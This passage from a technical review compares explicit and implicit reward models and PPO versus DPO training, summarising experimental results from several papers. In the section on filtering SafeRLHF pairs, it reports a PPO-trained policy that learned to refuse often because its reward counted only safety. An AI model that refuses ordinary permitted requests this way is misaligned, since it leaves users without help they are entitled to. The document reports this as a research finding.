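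On in-distribution data, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, roughly a tie. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. Across all the distribution shifts tested, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

The explicit model was also more accurate in two better-controlled tests. In one, Gemma-2B learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but a different model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the responses.

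One of these results looks like a ranking reversal. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model led the explicit one by 3.6 points in-distribution (75.3% to 71.7%) but trailed it by 2.0 points on the other datasets (66.3% to 68.3%). Both gaps are at least three times the standard error from random seeds, but that error is a rough estimate because it comes from only three seeds.

The explicit models did not always score higher. RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, has a reasoning category made up of maths and code. In that category, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored 73.6% after training on Chatbot Arena, while the explicit version scored 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit version scored higher, with 83.0% against 71.7%. Lin and colleagues had no reasoning tasks in their training data and did not explain the reversal.

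Both kinds of reward model also labeled new pairs for two further rounds of DPO. The policy trained on the explicit model's labels won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers, and the one trained on the implicit model's labels won 11.1%. So the difference in accuracy seemed to matter for training too, at least for this 2-billion-parameter model.

### Rewording favours explicit models, and a new subject can favour implicit ones

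*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguished two kinds of shift. In a token-level shift, the responses mean much the same as those in the training data but use different words. In a domain shift, the subject changes, for example from general chat to maths.

The experiment started from six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained into both an explicit and an implicit reward model, using the same pairs, the same loss and three random seeds, so the two kinds differed only in how they computed the score. Both reached over 99% accuracy on the training pairs, so neither had an advantage there.

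The main experiment trained the models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It tested them on 200 held-out pairs, the same pairs after GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and 200 pairs from each of three maths and code datasets. A second experiment trained the models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a maths dataset. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models, in percent.

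| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
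| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, average of four versions | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues also counted wins, treating accuracies within 1% of each other as a tie. Six models and three seeds give 18 comparisons per test. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model won all 18 on both the held-out pairs and the paraphrases, 13 in French and 16 in Spanish. The implicit model won 14 to 4 on RewardBench maths and 13 to 0, with 5 ties, on RewardBench code. On RewardMATH, each won 7.

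The tie band is narrow, since 1% of 200 pairs is only two pairs. A gap between two independent scores near 70% would have to reach about 9 points to be significant. Averaging over models and seeds makes the figures steadier, but every comparison uses the same 200 pairs, so the 18 wins out of 18 are not independent results. The gaps of about 11 points on the held-out and paraphrased pairs are convincing, but the gaps in French and Spanish are much weaker evidence.

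The ranking reversed most clearly on RewardBench maths. The implicit models led by 22 points after training on chat, but the explicit models led by 47 points after training on maths. In both cases, the trailing models were close to guessing. The test, the starting models and the methods were the same, so the ranking depended on the training data.

Razin and colleagues classify the second of these cases as a token-level shift because both datasets are about maths. That is a judgement call, since two maths datasets can differ in more than wording. "Comparable under domain shift" sometimes means that both kinds of reward model failed. For example, after training on maths, neither reached 50% on any version of UltraFeedback.

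The two studies disagree in places. With UltraFeedback as training data, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit model led in-distribution by less than 3 points on the two Gemma models and tied on Mistral-7B. The explicit version of Gemma-2B also had a large lead on reasoning. Razin and colleagues found an explicit lead of nearly 11 points in-distribution, but an implicit lead on RewardBench's maths and code. One possible reason for the differences is the amount of data, since Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. A larger explicit lead in-distribution when the dataset is small would fit what Shi and colleagues saw on GPT-2-large. But the two studies also used different models and different numbers of passes over the data, and neither varied dataset size on its own.

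### Why an implicit model can get a paraphrase wrong

A language model converts a text into an internal list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model scores a response by multiplying each number in the full response's representation by a learned weight and adding up the results. An implicit reward model instead adds up how much more likely each token is under the policy than under the reference model.

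Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the algebra simple, they held the hidden representations fixed and let only the final layer learn. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt and response together, and the angle brackets multiply two lists number by number and add up the products. The score of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Its exact words matter only through the representation.

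Suppose the preferred response is "The answer is yes" and the rejected one is "I would say no". If the network represents "The answer is certainly" much like "The answer is yes", one step of training raises the scores of both. Likewise, if it represents "I would say nope" much like "I would say no", the same step lowers both of their scores. The explicit model can therefore rank the paraphrases correctly without having seen "certainly" or "nope" in training.

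The implicit model scores responses using next-token probabilities, which must add up to one. Suppose that after "The answer is", it gives "yes" 40%, "certainly" 40% and "perhaps" 20%. Making "yes" more likely leaves less probability for the other words, including "certainly", which means nearly the same thing.

The formula for the implicit model compares every token in the new response with every token in the training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient

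$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p - q + s$$

$p$ is the probability of the new token in the training context, $q$ is the probability of the training token in the new context, and $s$ measures how closely the next-token predictions in the two contexts agree (the sum, over all tokens, of the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts). The coefficient multiplies the similarity of the two contexts' representations.

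In the example, $s = 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.36$. For "yes" the coefficient is $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56$, so its score goes up. For "certainly" it is $0 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.36 = -0.44$, so its score goes down, even though it means the same thing as "yes".

The rejected response has the opposite effect. If the probabilities after "I would say" are 40% for "no", 40% for "nope" and 20% for "maybe", lowering "no" raises "nope" by the same 0.44. If the two contexts don't influence each other, the model now scores "nope" above "certainly", so it ranks the paraphrased pair backwards even though it has learned the training pair.

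Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement in a few fixed phrases, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The paraphrases included "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original phrases. On the paraphrases the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. (With so few phrases to learn from, this is an extreme case. On UltraFeedback, paraphrasing brought the implicit models down to 57.9%, not to 2%.)

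They also proved a result for single-token responses, again with fixed representations. Both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit one has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that did not appear as responses in training. "Yes" and "no" now share a probability distribution with "certainly" and "nope", so any probability the first two gain or lose changes the other two by the same factor, and the implicit model scores those two equally. The explicit model can still rank them if the representations separate agreement from disagreement.

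The theory doesn't fully cover training in which all parameters are trainable, because the representations then change too. The experiments did train all parameters, and they still showed the predicted pattern on paraphrases. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ didn't affect this pattern, nor did removing the reference model from the implicit score or averaging the explicit model's representations over the whole response.

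This mechanism also explains why explicit models do worse than implicit ones far less often in their own domain than on a new subject. Held-out chat responses resemble the training responses in meaning and differ in wording, so they are closer to paraphrases than to a new domain. When the subject changes, a representation that separated good chat from bad may not separate correct maths from incorrect, and the explicit model loses its advantage. But losing that advantage would lead to something like a tie, so it doesn't explain why implicit models win by 22 points on maths. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

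### The rival explanation: checking is easier than generating

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why training a reward model and then a policy so often beats training the policy directly. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, RLHF and DPO should produce the same policy. The reward model also can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't in the preference pairs.

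They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO throughout to avoid comparing two different optimisers. The offline version learned directly from the human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. They trained both versions for the same number of steps.

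The online version won, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit ones on held-out pairs and better at picking the best of several summaries.

Swamy and colleagues attribute these results to the generation-verification gap. They suggest that neural networks need fewer examples to learn a simple function, such as judging a response, than a complicated one, such as writing it, even when the same network could represent both. RLHF would then learn a simple reward in its first stage and only have to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward in its second, while DPO would have to search among all policies. The sparse reward in Shi and colleagues' theory is an example of such a gap.

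There is some evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better.

The hypothesis also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when generating is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

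- They cut the summaries to two words. A policy that writes only two words hardly has to plan ahead. Online DPO now improved the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement here.

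The token-level explanation fits the ROUGE-L result just as well. ROUGE-L scores a paraphrase of the reference lower than an exact copy, so paying close attention to particular words is no longer a mistake. An implicit reward model should do relatively well on such a task whether or not generation is harder than verification.

The two-word test is better evidence for Swamy and colleagues, but it changed more than the difficulty of generation. GPT-4o, rather than humans, wrote and labelled the training summaries, and two-word summaries leave less room for paraphrase. The single-token theorem shows that the implicit model's problem with unseen words remains even when responses are short, but the two-word test didn't measure accuracy on unseen words.

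The results fit two other explanations less well. Adding prompts nearly tripled the number of pairs but barely changed the win rate, which suggests that online training doesn't help merely by providing more pairs. Online DPO also still improved the offline DPO policy when Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs sampled only from the SFT policy, which is evidence against the explanation that explicit reward models benefit more from varied data.

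They also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference dataset, and the online version's lead stayed between 10 and 12 points. Their hypothesis implies that the lead should disappear with unlimited data, but on this task it showed no sign of shrinking with more data.

### Ranking correct answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, even though it is also a policy. This counts against the generation-verification gap as an explanation for implicit models' lower accuracy.

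The implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, not on how large that probability is. Suppose the reference model gives a correct proof and an incorrect one a probability of one in a billion each. If training doubles the probability of the correct proof and halves that of the incorrect one, the implicit reward ranks them correctly, even though the model will still almost never write the correct proof.

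Their theorem makes this general. Suppose every correct response must score at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. An implicit model can achieve this even if its total probability of writing a correct response is at most

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

times that of the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this factor is about 7.4. A model that began with one success in a billion attempts could become a perfect judge and still succeed only about once in 135 million.

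Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no efficient general way to find a valid one. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred response was a valid cycle, and the rejected one was an ordering of the points that didn't form a cycle. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 200.

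Test accuracy was 99.3% for the implicit models and 98.0% for the explicit ones, which is a tie because the difference is two or three pairs. When prompted to produce cycles, the implicit models got none right on either the training or the test networks.

This refutes the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate correct responses in order to rank them, but it doesn't show that ranking is equally easy to learn in every task. The theorem proves that a suitable implicit model exists but doesn't establish how many examples DPO needs to find it. A cycle can also be checked one connection at a time, which suits an implicit model because its score is a sum over tokens. A task in which the error becomes clear only from the whole response could be harder for an implicit model.

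It also doesn't refute the main claim of Swamy and colleagues, which is about the policies that RLHF and DPO produce. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain differences between those policies. The two groups disagree about why explicit reward models are more accurate on held-out pairs. Swamy and colleagues think explicit models have a simpler function to learn, while Razin and colleagues point to the implicit models' reliance on particular words. Both factors could contribute.

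### Evidence from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what the user asks for. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses to the same task, and the responses in each set differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. Zhou and Li wrote a prompt for each response that makes it the best of the four. A score that ignored the prompt would get 50% of the pairs right, because the response it favoured in any pair would be better for one prompt and worse for another.

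In a comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 family, the explicit reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the DPO model, which served as the implicit one, got 55.4%. The explicit model led in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Its lead in reasoning doesn't contradict the implicit models' success on maths and code, because the maths and code answers in this benchmark are all correct and differ in style, so the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to spot a wrong solution. The two released models also weren't trained under matched conditions, so other differences in their training may have contributed to the gap.

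Some of the weakness also seems to come from how developers train implicit models. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Standard training constrains only the total score of a finished solution, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the training data equally well. A step's score may therefore reflect its formatting more than its correctness.

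One study kept the implicit score's form, a log-ratio of probabilities, but trained the running score after every token to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 for an implicit model trained with DPO. Accuracy at picking the best of several solutions rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. So the log-ratio form doesn't by itself prevent a model from judging steps well. But the study used maths problems with labels for correct answers, and it doesn't show that the same training would fix the problem with paraphrased chat.

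The generation-verification gap may not be a fixed property of a task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments with invented facts, models were reliably better at verifying facts than at generating them only within a certain range of exposure to the data. If this result holds more widely, an advantage that depends on the gap could appear or disappear as training data grows.

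*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes language models trained to judge responses. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on its own responses, didn't improve a policy of the same size. The paper's explanation is that the judge has to be more capable than the policy. This result differs from the summarisation experiments, where the size of the reward model made little difference, and it suggests that checking responses is sometimes too hard for a small model to do well.

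The source of the responses may also matter. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of DPO in several languages, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own responses. With pairs written by another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. This supports an explanation that Swamy and colleagues had doubted, that online training helps because the policy learns from its own responses. That explanation also fits one of their own results, in which a round of online DPO starting from the SFT policy did no better than offline DPO on pairs from the same policy. But it doesn't explain why fresh responses stopped helping when the summaries were two words long.

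Separate judges can also fail on unfamiliar responses. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter model differed only in whose responses they had trained on. All three became more accurate on held-out examples of the kind they had trained on, but the two trained on other models' responses didn't improve the policy, even though one of those models was stronger than the policy.

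## Does PPO or DPO give the better model, and on which tasks?

Developers release policies, not reward models, so PPO and DPO should be judged by the policies they train. Published findings on which method is better have changed several times. DPO beat PPO in the 2023 paper that introduced it. In 2024, several comparisons favoured PPO. By 2025, researchers were training with DPO on fresh responses from the current policy, and this version roughly matched reinforcement learning on chat, summarisation and maths.

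### DPO wins its first comparisons

In the simplest of their three tests, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward, both labelling the preference pairs and scoring the trained models. The researchers ran each method at several settings and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

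DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward. That version had a perfect reward model, so it lost because PPO failed to find the best policy for that reward. In theory, RLHF and DPO tie only if the optimisation is exact, and PPO's wasn't.

In the second test, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarized Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

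In a human study with 272 respondents, 58% preferred DPO's summary to PPO's. If each respondent counts once, the standard error is 3 points, so this is a clear lead. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Both figures are within noise of 50%, but changing the prompt changed which method came out ahead.

The third test, on dialogue, had no working PPO policy. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model that others had released, but couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untrained base model. They used best-of-128 reranking as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. So in 2023, the direct evidence for DPO over PPO came from the tests on film reviews and summaries.

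### PPO wins on dialogue and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why DPO was getting the best results on academic benchmarks while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude relied on reinforcement learning. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, they compared DPO and PPO on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses from the latest policy, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs.

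| Task and base model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
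| CodeContest problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's lead varies a lot between the rows. On safety it tied with iterative DPO, though its safe responses were more helpful. On 100 HH-RLHF prompts judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42 comparisons against ordinary DPO, lost 30 and tied 28. That 12-win lead is within noise, because its standard error is about 8.5 wins. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

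DPO's 0% on CodeContest looks more like a training failure than a measure of how good DPO is at code, because the model was writing meaningless snippets after one pass over the data.

Two other comparisons from 2024 also favoured PPO. In *Mixed Preference Optimization*, Gou and Nguyen (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. PPO's average reward was 2.51 on dialogue, against 1.50 for DPO, and 3.46 on summaries, against 2.91. The summaries result reverses the 2023 order on the same task, but the evidence is weak because the scores came from the reward model that PPO was trained to maximise. A policy can raise those scores without improving by other measures.

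The Tulu 2.5 experiments kept the preference data fixed and changed only the training method. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter, reports a 1.2-point gain from switching to PPO. PPO's lead over DPO reached 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. These gains are much smaller than most of the effects in the table above. The preference data also mattered. Across 14 datasets, the best results came from varied synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of each response.

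### Tuning explains the code result but not the dialogue result

Xu and colleagues made three changes to PPO:

- They normalised the advantages, which measure how much better than expected each response scored. Rescaling them within a batch stops a few extreme values from dominating an update.
- They raised the batch size from 64 responses to 512 by default.
- They let the reference model drift slowly towards the current policy, so that the KL penalty didn't hold the policy so close to where it started.

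On the introductory APPS problems, standard PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%.

Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the same problems. It would have beaten standard PPO by 16 points, but it lost to the improved version by 10. The model, task and feedback were the same, so tuning alone reversed the ranking.

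On the HH-RLHF dialogue task, by contrast, PPO beat DPO even without the three changes. Standard PPO scored 0.706 and DPO scored 0.611, and the three changes together raised PPO's score only to 0.718. Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO policy for dialogue, so this result didn't overturn an earlier one.

The third change, the moving reference model, also changes PPO's objective. RLHF and DPO share an objective only if both penalise divergence from the same fixed reference model. When the reference moves, PPO can move the policy further from the SFT model at the same nominal penalty. The moving reference added only about two points on the introductory problems, and that gain isn't evidence that PPO optimises the shared objective better.

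Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They kept DPO's learning rate fixed and searched over batch sizes, with a separate test of $\beta$. On HH-RLHF, DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 for values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, while PPO's worst score over the same range was 0.629, so the choice of $\beta$ within that range does not explain DPO's lower score.

Other settings may matter more for code. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. This happened less often when they raised a stabilising constant in the optimiser. The DPO run that ended at 0% on CodeContest could have diverged in the same way, but nobody has repeated it with a higher constant.

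### DPO suffers when the pairs are unlike the policy's own responses

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why DPO does worse. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains only one pair, in which A is preferred to B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The loss reaches its minimum when B has zero probability, however the rest is divided between A and C. A policy that gives A 10% and C 90% therefore fits the data as well as one that always gives A, even though no one has judged C.

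In their version of the example, the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty prevents RLHF from assigning it any probability. They conclude that DPO can reach every solution PPO can, as well as some bad ones PPO can't.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a real language model gives every response some probability. A reward model trained on the single pair can then also give C a high score. Every policy that DPO might find is the RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well. So the two methods can make the same mistakes, and any difference is in which mistakes each method tends to produce in training.

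A toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses suggests that DPO is more likely than PPO to favor responses outside the dataset. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 11% to 23%. The explicit reward model also scored such responses too highly, but PPO kept their probability low. Because PPO is online, its KL penalty also acts on responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

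The effect was large with real models. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on the SafeRLHF pairs. DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. They then added SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF, so that the reference model's outputs were closer to the preference data. DPO rose to 71.8%, while PPO barely changed, at 99.6%.

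The starting model mattered even more on APPS, where it accounted for most of PPO's lead over DPO. Using a 13-billion-parameter model without SFT, DPO solved 0.24% of problems and PPO solved 13.8%. When the model went through SFT first, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO 15.1%, which cut PPO's lead from more than 13 points to about 2.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in *Insights into Alignment*, which did not include PPO in the comparison. They trained Mistral-7B directly on preference data, with no SFT first, and DPO did poorly on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions scored by GPT-4. Two other offline methods, KTO and CPO, did about as well as they had with SFT, so the problem is not common to all offline training. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, while CPO drops the reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss.

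### Filtering the pairs can reverse the order

Xu and colleagues report that PPO won in all their experiments, but one in their appendix is an exception. The SafeRLHF dataset contains many pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs in two steps and retrained models with PPO and DPO.

| Preference pairs | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness |
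|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Without either kind | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

On the most heavily filtered data, DPO was much more helpful than PPO and about equally safe, and it had a better harmfulness score. Xu and colleagues explain that PPO's reward model learned to reward only safety, because every remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. Refusing to answer is always safe, so the PPO policy often refused.

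PPO worked as intended here, since it produced outputs that the reward model scored highly. The DPO model also became less helpful, but not by as much as the PPO model. A stronger optimiser is an advantage only when the reward is good, and this reward no longer measured half of what it was supposed to.

The comparison is flawed because the DPO runs started from the model with the extra round of SFT, whereas the PPO scores on the full data match those of the run without it. Starting from a better model could explain some of DPO's advantage in the last row, but probably not PPO's drop of almost ten points in helpfulness.

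Reward models also make ordinary errors. Gou and Nguyen's reward model was right on 73% of test pairs from HH-RLHF. More than half of the pairs in that dataset had reward scores within one point of each other, and the model was much less accurate on those pairs.

In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, using a larger reward model did not reliably help. Training a 13-billion-parameter policy against a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised some benchmark scores and not others, according to Interconnects. Adding more reasoning prompts didn't reliably help either. PPO also needs more than a good reward, since it did badly in the film-review and APPS experiments even with a perfect or nearly perfect one.

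### Fresh responses close most of the gap

PPO and standard DPO differ both in their losses and in whether they train online. Comparing offline with online DPO changes only the data.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, rather than PPO, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task. A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to ordinary user requests, which have no single right answer. Offline DPO learned from responses that the starting model had written, while a semi-online version refreshed the generating model only every few updates.

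The scores below are percentages, and for Math500 and NuminaMath they measure correct answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test responses to user requests, which GPT-4o judged.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
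| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO did worse in every comparison. Its training pairs came from the policy's own starting point, and the same checker or reward model labelled them, so responses from another source and worse labels can't be the cause. It did worse because its responses went out of date as the policy changed. In maths, refreshing the generator only every 100 updates matched fully online training, so slightly old responses seem to be fine.

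Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on three maths tests and two chat benchmarks, using two judges for each chat benchmark, which makes seven measures. On six of them, offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement over the starting model. The exception was AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, at 24%. These results don't show that online training matters more when a program can check the answers.

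Online DPO and GRPO tied in maths. On Arena-Hard, the winner depended on the judge. Online DPO led 60.1 to 55.0 when an earlier version of GPT-4 judged, and GRPO led 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o did. Both gaps are larger than the published confidence intervals can explain. The two policies were the same in both comparisons, so the change of judge caused the reversal.

Length may be one reason to distrust such judges. Lanchantin and colleagues found that policies trained on user requests wrote increasingly long responses because the reward model tended to favour length, and they had to correct for this when choosing which checkpoint to test. The Tulu 2.5 policies trained with PPO were also very wordy, and they scored highly on AlpacaEval, even on the version that adjusts for length.

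### Online DPO against PPO itself

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Its DPO was also online. Every policy started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on the task. Each algorithm got the same compute budget and was tested with three values for each of three settings. The researchers then used a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge to measure how often each algorithm's best version beat the SFT model on 200 prompts.

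| Algorithm | Wins on Reddit summaries | Wins on HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that lacks PPO's cap on the size of each update. IPO is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss meant to prevent overfitting.

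Online DPO's win rate was 11 points higher than PPO's on summaries and 10 points higher on dialogue. With 200 prompts, two independent win rates in this range have to differ by about 9.4 points to be statistically significant, and both leads are only slightly more than that. PPO did badly, but GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline did at least about as well as DPO on both tasks, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning in general is worse than DPO.

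Incomplete tuning may again explain this result. The hyperparameter search for PPO covered the learning rate, KL penalty weight and sampling temperature, but not batch size, advantage normalisation or updates to the reference model, which are the changes that made PPO perform well on code. But PPO hardly needed those changes on dialogue in the earlier experiments, and it still lost to online DPO here.

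The judge is another source of doubt. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a policy that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of the time, but GRPO won 75%. Either the judge is more accurate on these responses than on the ones used to test it, or its mistakes favour some policies.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite order on dialogue, with PPO at 0.718 and iterative DPO at 0.678. That gap is less than half of PPO's lead over ordinary DPO. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. Together, the dialogue experiments don't establish whether PPO or DPO is better on fresh data. But they do show that fresh data helps DPO, as Swamy and colleagues also found on summarisation.

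### Code is the main exception

Iterative DPO did worse than plain SFT on the programming benchmarks APPS and CodeContest, even though it trained on fresh responses with nearly perfect labels from test cases. Why does DPO fail here when it ties with GRPO on maths problems, whose answers can also be checked?

One difference is how the teams handled problems the model couldn't solve. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per APPS problem and, if none was correct, used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which reintroduced text unlike the policy's own. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any maths problem on which the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. This could explain the different results, but neither team tested it, and the models and tasks also differed.

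Another possibility, suggested by Shi and colleagues' theory, is that the policy model is too weak for problems as hard as programming contests, and online DPO can't make up for that weakness. PPO's advantage on APPS also changed with model size, so it is hard to attribute to the task alone.

The ranking of other methods can also depend on the task. In Spangher and colleagues' results, IPO tied with online DPO on summaries but trailed it by 18 points on dialogue. IPO also beat PPO by 11 points on summaries and lost to it by 8 on dialogue, but the 8-point gap is within noise, so the order may not have reversed.

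For a developer choosing between online methods, the training task may matter more than the algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially scored 47.4% on Math500. Its score rose to 58.7% after online DPO on maths problems, but fell to 35.0% after online DPO on user requests. The difference between online DPO and GRPO on that test was 0.6 points. Training on both kinds of task at once gave 57.3%, with good results on user requests too.

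The choice between methods that perform about equally well could then depend on memory use and speed. Online DPO trains on only two responses per prompt, so its training step uses less memory than GRPO's. Semi-online DPO can also generate many responses in parallel between refreshes.

### Nobody has properly tested whether more pairs change the winner

The theory that DPO overtakes RLHF as the number of preference pairs grows is about trained policies, so a direct test would train PPO and DPO on several dataset sizes from the same source and compare the resulting policies. Each of the published experiments lacks some part of this test.

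Saeidi and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT and trained it on subsets of different sizes from UltraFeedback, which has 63,000 preference pairs. They did not include a PPO policy. DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO all got their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Nika and colleagues assume in their error bounds that DPO keeps improving as pairs are added. If DPO stops improving at 10,000 pairs, a larger dataset won't help it overtake PPO.

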